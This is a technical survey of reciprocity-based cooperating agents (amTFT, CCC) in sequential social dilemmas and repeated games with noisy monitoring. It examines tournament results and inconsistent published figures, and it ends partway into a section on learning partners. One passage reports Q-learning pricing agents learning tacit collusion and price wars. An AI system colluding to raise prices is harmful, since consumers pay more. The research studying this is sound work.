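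Making mistakes rarer does not reduce the share of time the agents spend feuding. Suppose that in each round each agent has the same small chance of doing the opposite of what its rules prescribe. With $k = 1$, a mistake by either agent starts a feud, which ends only when the agent whose turn it is to punish cooperates by mistake. Feuds therefore start at twice the rate at which they end, so in the long run the agents spend about two-thirds of their time feuding. Rarer mistakes make both the feuds and the periods of peace between them last longer.

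A positive threshold can stop the chain of retaliation. With $T = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 1.2$, B has to defect three times before A reacts. The debit is then 3, so A must inflict a loss of at least $1.2 \times 3 = 3.6$, which two steps of punishment achieve. A's two defections add 2 to the account that B keeps. This is below the threshold, so B does not retaliate. The 2 stays in B's account, however, so a later punishment may provoke a response. The threshold also lets each agent defect twice without consequences.

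Some trained agents can escape mutual defection. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) describes agents that judge how cooperative their partner is from a sequence of its actions, and adjust their own policy to match. In self-play they reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starting policies. When both started by defecting, each was likely to take the other for a defector, as two feuding amTFT agents do. They escaped partly because of how the game works. In Apple-Pear, a fruit-collecting game, an agent close to the fruit it prefers will pick it up under either policy, so even a defector sometimes looks cooperative, which draws its partner toward cooperation.

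To prevent feuds, Clifton and Riché's L-TFT agents announce when they are punishing, and an agent does not punish while its partner is punishing it. It also stops updating its estimates of the partner's policy during that time, so the punishment does not count as evidence of defection. With this rule, B's accident would lead to one punishment and no reply. But the agents must be able to trust the announcement. A dishonest partner could announce a punishment whenever it wanted to defect, and a victim that obeyed the rule would never retaliate.

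Both agents could also defect during the punishment. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players can revise their actions at random moments before a deadline, and only the final actions earn a payoff. In its limited-retaliation strategies, if either player deviates from the cooperative plan, both defect for a set fraction of the remaining time and then return to the plan. The deviator defects to protect itself from the retaliation it knows is coming. Hao and colleagues derive the conditions under which these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which makes the threat credible.

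The partner in Theorem 1 behaves in much the same way, since it defects while the agent punishes it and then returns to cooperation. If two amTFT agents both followed this rule after a defection by either of them, B would defect alongside A in round 1 and both would cooperate in round 2. With $k = 1$ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule is Pavlov, which is subgame-perfect for $\delta \geq 1/2$. However, the agents would have to agree on when a punishment starts and how long it lasts. Both can see every defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents that estimate debits from their own noisy rollouts may disagree about whether a defection has occurred.

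## How did that agent perform in the Coins and Pong games?

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in two video games, pairing it with agents that always cooperated, agents that always defected, other amTFT agents, and a version of grim trigger. amTFT did well in Coins, but the published figures for the other game, a version of Pong, contradict each other.

### The two games

In Coins, a red and a blue player move around a 5-by-5 board. When there is no coin on the board, one appears with probability 0.1 at each step, in a random place and in one of the two colors. A player collects a coin by moving onto it and gets 1 point whatever its color. If the coin was the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

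If half the coins are red and two players who want the same coin are equally likely to reach it first, the average rewards per coin, yours first, are as follows.

| | Partner takes only its own color | Partner takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only your own color** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| **You take every coin** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives the same values for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but 1.5 for a lone defector. A player could earn 1.5 only if more than one coin appeared at a time, but the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma with either value.

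Punishment in Coins has to last much longer than in the matrix game. A player gains 1 point by stealing a coin. Under mutual defection, each player earns 0.5 points less per coin than under cooperation, and on average at most one coin appears every ten steps, so a punished player loses no more than 0.05 points per step. At the discount factor of 0.98 that Lerer and Peysakhovich used in training, amTFT must punish for at least 26 steps to cancel the gain from one stolen coin.

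The Pong Player's Dilemma changes the rewards of the Atari game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A player who gets the ball past the other's paddle receives 1 point, and the other loses 2. Every score lowers the players' total by 1, so together they do best by keeping the ball in play forever.

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the own-reward and summed-reward training 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong. Each Coins run lasted 40,000 games, averaging 500 steps each, and each Pong run lasted 38,000 games. The Coins agents received the positions of the players and the coin, while the Pong agents learned from the pixels on the screen.

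In Coins, agents trained on their own reward learned to pick up every coin, and agents trained on the summed reward learned to pick up only their own color. In Pong, the selfish agents tried to score, and the cooperative ones hit the ball gently back and forth.

### Results in Coins

For the tournament, Lerer and Peysakhovich used games of fixed length, which made payoffs easier to compare. The table shows the average total reward of the strategy on the left against each partner.

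| | Cooperative | Defecting | amTFT | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| **Defecting** | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| **Grim trigger** | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

They summarized each strategy with three measures. Write $S_1(X,Y)$ for the reward of a player using strategy $X$ against a partner using $Y$, and $S_2(X,Y)$ for the partner's reward. With $C$ for the cooperative policy and $D$ for the defecting one,

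$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SelfMatch}(X) &= S_1(X,X),\\
\text{Safety}(X) &= S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D),\\
\text{IncentC}(X) &= S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D).
\end{aligned}$$

SelfMatch is what a strategy earns against itself. Safety is the strategy's reward against a defector minus what it would have earned by defecting too, so a negative value is the amount it loses by being exploited. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting. For amTFT, IncentC is $65 - 32 = 33$.

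| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defecting | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two cooperative agents collect about 68 coins each, all of their own color. When a cooperative agent meets a defector, it scores −56 and the defector scores 109. These rewards are consistent with the defector taking all 68 of its own coins and about 61 percent of its partner's. The cooperative agent scores 58 points less than it would by defecting, and the defector gains 41 points by exploiting it.

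The defecting policy has perfect Safety by definition. Two defectors take each other's coins and end up with almost nothing. A partner that cooperates with a defector loses 58 points, so it has a strong incentive to defect as well.

amTFT is the only one of the four with a positive IncentC. A defector earns 109 from a cooperative agent but only 32 from amTFT, less than half of what it would earn by cooperating. amTFT pays for this protection because it starts by cooperating and keeps returning to cooperation. If rewards accumulate evenly over the game, its −14 and the defector's 32 both fit an agent that cooperates for about 28 percent of the time and punishes for the rest.

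amTFT earns 5 points less with itself than the cooperative policy does. False alarms probably explain part of this. With a cooperative partner, amTFT earns 69 and the partner 65, which would fit an agent that wrongly punishes its partner for about 2 percent of the game. Two amTFT agents that made errors at this rate, but never retaliated, would earn about 66 each. They earned 63, so they may have answered some of the false punishments with punishments of their own. If so, the feuds were short or rare. But the table gives no margins of error, and differences of 2 or 3 points may be chance.

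### Why grim trigger defected

Grim trigger performed almost identically to the defecting policy. It earned 109 with a cooperative partner, the same as a defector, so it must have begun to defect very early, even though its partner was cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich based this agent on Munoz de Cote and Littman's approach, but the agent had to punish within a single game. It predicted what its own cooperative policy would do in the partner's place, and if the partner did anything else, it defected for the rest of the game.

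In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule works because any action other than cooperation is a defection. In Coins, however, several equally short routes lead to a coin two squares up and two squares to the right. Two cooperative policies from separate training runs may prefer different routes, and when no coin is on the board, it hardly matters where either player moves. The policies also choose their actions partly at random, so even two copies of the same policy will sometimes choose different actions.

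If the punishment is permanent, one such difference is enough to trigger it for the rest of the game. Two cooperative policies that chose the same action 99 percent of the time would have a 37 percent chance of agreeing at every step over 100 steps, and less than a 1 percent chance over 500.

Grim trigger could instead tolerate a certain number of unexpected actions, but counting them would be a poor way to measure harm, because a single step onto a partner's coin does more damage than any number of detours across an empty board. amTFT avoids this problem because a harmless detour has a debit near zero.

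Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for patient players, while tit-for-tat usually is not. With learned policies, however, the strategy modeled on tit-for-tat sustained cooperation and the one modeled on grim trigger did not. The outcome depended on whether an agent could recognize a defection.

### Conflicting figures for Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich's full table for Pong gives these average rewards. (The captions for the two games appear to be swapped in the original.)

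| | Cooperative | Defecting | amTFT | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | −1 | −26 | −4 | −21 |
| **Defecting** | 13 | −7 | −4 | −6 |
| **amTFT** | 0 | −11 | −2 | −8 |
| **Grim trigger** | 8 | −7 | −4 | −7 |

Each point gives the scorer a reward of 1 and the other player −2, so we can work out the match scores. A defector beats a cooperative agent 13 to 0, and two defectors score about 7 points each. amTFT loses to a defector by roughly 9 to 6.

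The three measures should follow from this table by subtraction. They do for Coins, but for Pong several of the results do not match the summary table in the same paper. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) gives a third set of figures, from another Pong tournament with the same 18 pairs of trained agents. That tournament was mainly meant to compare amTFT with CCC, an agent that needs less computation to run.

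| Measure | Summary table | Calculated from full table | Peysakhovich and Lerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT, Safety | −1 | −4 | −5.2 |
| amTFT, IncentC | 2.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Grim trigger, IncentC | −18 | −15 | not tested |
| Cooperative, Safety | −18 | −19 | −18.4 |

The full table contains whole numbers, and rounding can change the difference between two of them by at most 1. That could explain the last row but none of the others.

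The most important conflict between the two tables is over IncentC. In the full table, a partner gets −4 against amTFT whether it always cooperates or always defects, so it has no reason to cooperate. In the summary table, it gains 2.5 by cooperating. The other tournament agrees with the summary table on IncentC and with the full table on Safety. In Pong, amTFT probably gives its partner a small incentive to cooperate and loses 4 or 5 points to a defector, but this conclusion depends on choosing between inconsistent figures from the same two researchers.

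All three sets of figures support the weaker conclusion that exploiting a cooperative agent in Pong is very profitable but exploiting amTFT is not. In the full table, a defector's reward falls from 13 against the cooperative policy to −4 against amTFT.

### What the tournament left out

The tournament included only four strategies, all built from the same two kinds of policy. IncentC compares a partner that always cooperates with one that always defects, so a positive value doesn't show that cooperation is the partner's best response. A partner might do better by cooperating most of the time and stealing a coin whenever its debit was low enough to go unpunished. Theorem 1 rules this out when the agent knows every value exactly and tolerates no debit, but the trained agents had only estimates.

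Fixed-length games also let a player avoid the full punishment by stealing coins near the end. The full punishment needs at least 26 steps, so a partner that knew when the game would end could steal every coin it could reach in the last 25. None of the tournament's agents did this deliberately, because they had trained on games of random length and had no clock.

The obvious way to look for such weaknesses is to train a partner against the finished agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in Coins, where a selfish learner came to cooperate with amTFT. They also tried it in Pong, but the threat of punishment only matters there to a learner that gives a lot of weight to distant rewards, and their training algorithm became unstable with that weighting. These experiments therefore don't show whether a trained opponent could exploit amTFT in Pong.

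The simulations also take a lot of computation. An agent that ran two batches of 100 simulations at every move, with 50 steps in each simulation, would simulate 10,000 steps for every real one. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a neural network could replace the simulations with extra training. They kept the partner's cooperative policy fixed while the learner mixed cooperative, defecting and random actions, so that the training data included what follows a defection. The resulting agent maintained cooperation, though less efficiently than one that used simulations. They did not report an equivalent for Pong.

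### Later tests

No other group appears to have repeated the whole tournament. Stastny and colleagues came closest in 2021, when they built a generalized amTFT and used it in Coins and an asymmetric variant. Their version can pursue goals other than maximizing total reward, because they wanted to study agents that disagree about what cooperation means.

Researchers still use Coins, usually to test other methods. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) describes a league with a wider range of agents, including one that plans by searching ahead. Each pair played 32 games of 50 rounds. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes Coins, with the same board size and rewards, in a set of tests for models that process both images and text. Its Pong is the ordinary version, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* extends Coins to four players. *SocialJax* (2025),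 a collection of social dilemmas for testing learning algorithms, does not include amTFT as a baseline.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, adapted amTFT's switching rule for an agent that cannot see its partner's rewards. The agent estimates how much worse the partner's action is than the one it expected from a cooperative partner, and adds up these shortfalls. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit through good behavior to offset a later defection.

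Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a partner that learned by a standard method, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When their agent always cooperated, it earned 0.7 per round and the partner 3.7. When it could switch to defection, the two together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6.

Switching brought no clear benefit in CleanUp-Lite, where players must clean a river for apples to grow. The pair earned 16 in total with switching and 18 without it, and the margins of error overlapped. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. They didn't run the original amTFT in any of their games, so their results don't show whether their simpler rule works better than the one it replaced.

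## What if the partner's actions cannot be observed?

amTFT has to see what its partner does, because it compares each action with the one a cooperative partner would have taken. In many games an agent sees only the consequences, and bad luck can look just like defection. A shop that loses customers may have a competitor offering secret discounts, or people may simply be buying less.

A player that punishes every bad result will sometimes punish a partner that did nothing wrong, but if it never punishes, its partner can defect freely. Deterring defection in these games therefore requires carrying out the threat sometimes, which lowers rewards even when nobody defects.

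### Punishment on the path of play

Economists met this problem when they studied cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms each choose how much to produce and then see only the market price. The price depends on their total output and on a random level of demand that no firm observes. Each firm limits its output to keep the price high. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, they all switch to their Cournot output, the amount they would produce in a single-round equilibrium. This price war lasts for a fixed number of periods, and then the firms limit their output again.

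In equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes low, and every firm knows that low demand is the cause. Each firm takes part anyway because it expects the others to raise their output, and its best reply is to raise its own. If they all agreed to overlook low prices, nothing would deter a firm from overproducing.

A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit equals the expected loss from the added risk. Green and Porter give an example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. The price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. A price war breaks out about once a year, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none has produced more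 than its share.

Longer or more frequent price wars deter cheating better, but they also cost the cartel more. Porter showed in a companion paper that the firms earn the most overall by accepting less than the monopoly profit in normal periods, which reduces the punishment they need.

### The cost of false alarms

Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture slides *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, gives a small example using the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. The slides subtract 1 from each payoff; the figures below add it back. The players do not see each other's actions, but after each round both see the same signal, which is either good or bad. The payoffs are now averages. The reward a player actually receives depends only on its own action and the signal, so the player learns nothing more from it about the other's action.

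Let $p$ be the probability of a good signal when both players cooperate, and $q$ the probability when one of them defects. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$. Defecting gains a player 1 and makes a bad signal 40 percentage points more likely. To deter it, a bad signal must therefore cost each player at least $1/0.4 = 2.5$ in future reward. But a bad signal also follows one round in ten when both cooperate, so the threat costs each player the equivalent of $0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.25$ per round. The best average payoff is

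$$v = 3 - \frac{1-p}{p-q} = 2.75.$$

The players can achieve this with a tolerant version of grim trigger. After a bad signal, they use a random draw that both can see to determine whether they forgive it or defect forever.

| Discount factor | Chance that a bad signal ends cooperation | Average payoff | Average payoff if every bad signal ends cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95% | 2.75 | 2.74 |
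| 0.90 | 16% | 2.75 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.4% | 2.75 | 1.18 |

More patient players can punish less often, but each punishment then destroys more of what they value, and the two effects cancel exactly. Ordinary grim trigger does worse as players become more patient, because a false alarm eventually ends cooperation for good. Neither version deters defection when the discount factor is below about 0.59.

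Better signals help, and in this game reducing false alarms helps more than catching nearly every defection. If defection produced a bad signal nine times in ten instead of five, the best payoff would rise from 2.75 to 2.875. If instead cooperation produced a bad signal only once in a hundred rounds, the best payoff would rise from 2.75 to 2.98.

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) shows that players often need only two extreme responses, forgiving completely or giving up altogether. The paper studies sets of payoffs instead of searching through strategies. A set is self-generating if the players can obtain each pair of payoffs in it by choosing some actions today and moving tomorrow to a pair in the set that depends on the signal, with neither player gaining by deviating today. As Wolitzky explains, every pair in a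 bounded self-generating set is the payoff of some equilibrium in which the players respond only to public signals, and the largest such set contains all the payoffs of these equilibria. The paper also proves a "bang-bang" property, by which efficient equilibria need only the extreme points of the set as rewards and punishments. In the example, the players therefore gain nothing extra by cutting their cooperation slightly after each bad signal.

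The 0.25 is lost because a bad signal doesn't show which player may have defected, so both have to be punished. With a separate signal about each player, the one with the bad signal could compensate the other instead. In one of Wolitzky's variants, a player whose own signal is bad pays the other $1/(p-q)$, or 2.5 in the example, and both defect forever if it refuses. The payments cancel out on average, so sufficiently patient players get the full 3.

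Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024) gives a general bound, which holds in every Nash equilibrium whatever each player observes:

$$\text{gain from deviating} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times\text{detectability}\times\text{variance of payoffs on the path}}.$$

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If players see every action, detectability is infinite, and their payoffs need not vary while they cooperate. If the signals are noisy, payoffs must vary, so good and bad periods alternate even when everyone follows the plan.

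### When each player sees something different

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they all know when a price war has begun. Cooperation is harder to sustain if each player gets its own signal.

Wolitzky illustrates this with a game of two rounds. The players first play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each then gets a separate noisy signal of what the other did. In the second round they do best if both choose "good", but "bad" is the best reply to "bad", so they could use it as a punishment. Suppose both are certain to cooperate in the first round. A player whose signal suggests defection will then attribute it to noise. Its partner's signal is independent, so the player has no reason to expect "bad" from its partner and chooses "good". The partner could therefore have defected without being punished.

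Both players therefore defect in the first round of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player's strategy is its only best response. This is true whenever the signals are imperfect, however accurate they are. Theorists have found equilibria that avoid the problem, for example by having each player randomize so that its partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Wolitzky says it is debatable how realistic these equilibria are, since a player has to react to signals that give it no information.

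A program can easily react to such signals if its designer fixes the rule in advance. It will punish after a bad result whether or not the partner is likely to have defected.

### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed an agent of this kind, called consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). It uses only its own rewards to choose between two policies. It plays the cooperative policy as long as its average reward is high enough, and the defecting policy otherwise. The two policies come from the same two kinds of self-play as amTFT's.

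This works if low rewards eventually reveal an uncooperative partner, which requires the game to be reward-ergodic. For every pair of policies, player $i$'s average reward must converge to a fixed rate that does not depend on the starting state:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} r^i_k = \rho^i_{\pi_1\pi_2} \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

A fishing game in which one early mistake could wipe out the fish would not qualify, because after such a mistake the agent's rewards would stay low forever, no matter how well its partner behaved.

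Write $\rho_{CC}$ for the agent's rate when both players cooperate and $\rho_{CD}$ for its rate when it cooperates and its partner defects. The agent cooperates when its average reward so far exceeds

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the agent more lenient. (In amTFT, the same letter stands for the severity of punishment.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a threshold of $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$.

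### The two guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about the long run. They assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, which amTFT also requires, and that the defecting policies form a Nash equilibrium that gives both players less reward than cooperation. They also assume that an agent that mixes periods of cooperation and defection earns at least $\rho_{CC}$ against a cooperator.

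The first guarantee is that if the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards converge to their rates under mutual cooperation. By the last assumption, the agent's average reward will eventually exceed $T$ by a fixed margin, so its total reward will exceed $tT$ by an ever larger surplus. If both players cooperate from some point on, then by ergodicity their later rewards will average more than $T$ after a limited number of steps, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. A large enough surplus offsets any shortfall before then. Once the agent has such a surplus, it is very unlikely to defect again, and the few defections before that have no effect on the long-run average.

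The second guarantee is that if the partner's behavior keeps the agent's long-run average below $T$, the partner earns at most $\rho_{DD}$, its rate under mutual defection. From some point on, the agent's average stays below the threshold, so the agent always defects. Because the defecting policies form an equilibrium, the partner cannot average more than $\rho_{DD}$ against a defecting agent. It would have earned more by cooperating.

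The assumption about mixing can fail if cooperation takes several steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room in which agents cooperate by walking to the left and defect by walking to the right. An agent that kept switching between the two might stay in the middle and earn nothing. They suggest two thresholds, a low one at which the agent starts to defect and a higher one at which it cooperates again, so that it keeps to each policy for longer.

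### What the guarantees leave open

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CCC does better than amTFT against a constant defector, because amTFT keeps forgiving the defector. CCC earns 0 in the first round, then defects and earns 1 in each later round.

A subtler partner can do better by defecting only occasionally. With a threshold of 2.7, it can defect in just under a tenth of all rounds once the agent has built up a surplus. The agent's average stays above 2.7, so it keeps cooperating, and the partner earns almost 3.1 per round instead of 3. The second guarantee does not cover this case, because the agent's average never falls below the threshold. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could also defect more than 100 times in a row before CCC reacted. Morri and colleagues' agent does not let past cooperation offset later defections in this way, but it has to observe the partner's actions.

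CCC also forgives differently from amTFT, returning to cooperation once its average reward has recovered rather than after a set time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average can recover only if the partner cooperates while CCC defects, which gives CCC a reward of 4 per round. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize", and it has the same effect as the compensation payments in Wolitzky's variant. If the partner defects to protect itself, CCC gets 1 per round and never returns to cooperation.

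This can trap two CCC agents. Suppose both have a threshold of 2.7, and B defects by accident in the first round.

| Round | A and B | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates, defects by mistake | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | defects, cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | defects, defects | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Both averages are now below the threshold, and mutual defection will never raise them above it. The first guarantee doesn't apply, because neither agent has a partner that always cooperates. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the threshold would be 1.8, and both agents would cooperate again in the third round. With the stricter threshold, the same accident in round 100 would do no harm, since A's average would fall only to 2.97. An early accident is dangerous because the agents have not yet built up a surplus.

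### A threshold for games that end

Early results are also the least reliable in games with random rewards. Suppose exploitation lowers the agent's reward by an average of 0.5 per step, and the reward varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 2. After 16 steps, the expected loss is 8, and the standard deviation of the total reward is also 8. After 400 steps, the expected loss is 200 and the standard deviation is only 40, so the agent can easily tell exploitation from bad luck.

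Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore let the threshold change over time. The agent simulates one batch of games in which both players cooperate and another in which it cooperates with a defector. It compares its actual total reward at step $t$ with

$$\hat T^t = (1-\alpha)\,\bar R^{\,t}_{CC} + \alpha\,\bar R^{\,t}_{CD}.$$

Here $\bar R^{\,t}_{CD}$ is the average total reward in the exploited games. For the cooperative games, the agent uses a low percentile of the total reward, $\bar R^{\,t}_{CC}$, instead of the average. With the 10th percentile, for example, nine out of ten simulated cooperative games have a higher total at that step. Using a low percentile allows for random rewards, unusual starting positions, and partners who cooperate differently from the agent.

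A lower percentile or a higher $\alpha$ means fewer false alarms but more missed defections. Peysakhovich and Lerer plot an example with the 10th percentile and $\alpha = 0.05$, in which cooperative games stay mostly above the threshold and games with a defector soon fall below it.

Each batch contains 32 games, which the agent advances by one step for every step of the real game. This takes 64 simulated steps per move, compared with 10,000 in the earlier amTFT example. The designer can also calculate the thresholds once, before deploying the agent. During play, CCC does not need to observe its partner's actions or rewards, but training the cooperative policy still requires both players' rewards.

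### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. Each agent moves around its own 5-by-5 shore and cannot see the other side. Young fish appear on either side and mature as they swim across. An agent earns 1 point for catching a young fish and 3 for a mature one.

An agent cooperates by letting young fish pass. If one fish appears on each side and the agents catch every fish they try for, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 4 points (1 from the young fish on its own side and 3 from the mature fish its partner let through), and its partner gets nothing. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, but here neither agent can see what the other chose.

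The hidden half of the lake also made training harder. An agent that has just eaten a young fish may see the same water as an agent that has just let one swim away, even though the second has given its partner a chance to earn 3 points. Learning methods that estimate the value of what the agent sees could not find the cooperative policy, so Peysakhovich and Lerer instead used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly according to the rewards that follow.

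Fifty pairs of agents trained on their own rewards, and another 50 pairs trained on the sum of both partners' rewards. The selfish agents tried to catch every fish, while the others learned to leave the young ones. In 22 test matches, the CCC agent kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon stopped letting defectors exploit it.

The tournament games lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents met only partners they had not trained with. Two CCC agents earned high rewards together, so the trap described above cannot have been common. Defectors could not easily exploit CCC, and a partner earned more against CCC by always cooperating than by always defecting. The theorem does not guarantee protection against slight cheating, and, as in the amTFT tournament, no partner tried it.

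### When outcomes mislead

Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared CCC with amTFT in Pong, where both agents can see everything. They then made the game riskier by changing the penalty for conceding from a certain 2 points to $2/p$ points with probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$, a player that concedes loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which still averages 2. The table gives the same three measures as before: a strategy's reward against itself (SelfMatch), its safety from a defector (Safety) and its partner's incentive to cooperate (IncentC).

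| | Ordinary: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Risky: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Defecting | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT with far less computation. Its small leads in Safety and IncentC mean little, because the published figures for amTFT vary by more than that.

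In the risky version, CCC lost 12.2 points to a defector, and its partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, so the threat no longer deterred defection. A defector scores about 13 times in a match against a cooperative agent. The chance that none of those points causes the agent a loss is $0.9^{13}$, or about 25 percent, so CCC would have no evidence of defection in a quarter of such matches. The defector would have to score 29 times to bring that chance below 5 percent. CCC's guarantees still apply in the long run, but the 1,000-step matches were too short for its losses to average out.

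amTFT judges the partner's action by what the partner can expect to gain from it. Scoring earns the partner 1 point in both versions, and the average cost of conceding is the same, so the expected debit does not change. amTFT can react to a shot that happened to do no damage. Its simulations do become noisier, because some of them include a loss of 20 points, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that it needs large batches to compensate. Noisier estimates may also explain why two amTFT agents did worse together in the risky game, at −3.6 instead of −1.6.

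Some of these differences are probably due to chance. If matches in both versions were equally long, the cooperative policy should lose the same amount to a defector on average, yet its Safety differs by 5.2 points between the versions. CCC's drops of 7.6 in Safety and 9 in IncentC are larger, but not overwhelmingly so. The calculation of what CCC can observe is better evidence of its weakness than the exact scores.

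People also judge by outcomes, even when they can see intentions. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which one person chose between two dice to decide how to split money with another. One die usually led to an equal split, and the other usually led to an unfair one. The recipients' responses depended heavily on how the die landed rather than on which die was chosen. CCC would also respond to how the die landed, while an agent like amTFT would respond to the choice of die. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that good agents will have to combine both kinds of evidence, but they did not build one that does.

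### Price wars between learning agents

CCC's designers wrote its punishment rule themselves. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) asked whether learning agents would learn such a rule on their own in a market like Green and Porter's. Two agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each reward. They repeatedly chose how much to produce, knowing only the last market price. The price was either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus their total output.

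If a firm produces 75, its share of the monopoly output, and sees a price of 140, it cannot tell whether its rival also produced 75 and demand was low, or its rival produced 95 and demand was high.

Across 1,000 training sessions, the agents usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, and they then earned considerably more than in the competitive equilibrium. When the price fell low enough, they started a price war, which was fiercest at the beginning and faded over several rounds until they returned to their earlier output. Both cheating and low demand set off these wars. As the theory predicts, the agents made less profit when the price was a less reliable guide to the rival's output.

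Later work shows that recovery can depend on both agents having the same information. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning agents that could both see demand kept their prices above the competitive level, but charged less when demand was high because undercutting is most profitable then. When only one agent could see demand, the other responded to these lower prices as if they were defections. The resulting price wars spread to periods of low demand, until prices were low all the time.

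A price war followed by a recovery does not prove that the agents are punishing each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined Q-learning agents that respond to each other's past prices and found that their play returns to the same point after any disturbance. Prices would therefore recover in the same way even if the price war did nothing to make cheating unprofitable.

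## What happens when the partner is still learning?

The partner in Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem knows exactly how amTFT will respond to a defection. A learning partner has to find out by defecting, being punished, and connecting the loss with its own earlier action. If its training method can't make that connection, the threat will not deter it, no matter how severe the punishment is.

### How a learner discovers a threat

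Suppose a learner without memory cooperates with probability $p$ in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and its partner plays tit-for-tat. The partner copies the learner's last move, so it also cooperates with probability $p$. The learner's average reward is

$$3p^2 + 4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 2p,$$

so it earns the most by always cooperating. In any single round, however, it earns 1 more by defecting. The retaliation comes one round later and costs it 3. A training method that credits each action only with the reward from the same round will teach the learner to defect. One that also counts the next round can teach it to cooperate.

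Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, each of which is one full play of the game. Most methods credit an action only with later rewards from the same episode. A punishment that starts in the next episode still lowers the learner's rewards, but these methods cannot attribute the loss to the earlier defection. The learner is trained as if its partner just happened to be hostile in some episodes, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply to a hostile partner is to defect.

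Permanent punishment also gives a learner little chance to compare cooperation with defection. A learner has to try different actions, so it will soon defect against grim trigger, and for the rest of that game it can't observe what cooperation would have earned. If the punishment ends, the learner can make the comparison many times.

### Teaching a learner to cooperate

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT as a teacher in Coins. They paired a Teacher, whose strategy was fixed, with a Learner, an untrained agent that used deep reinforcement learning to maximize its own reward.

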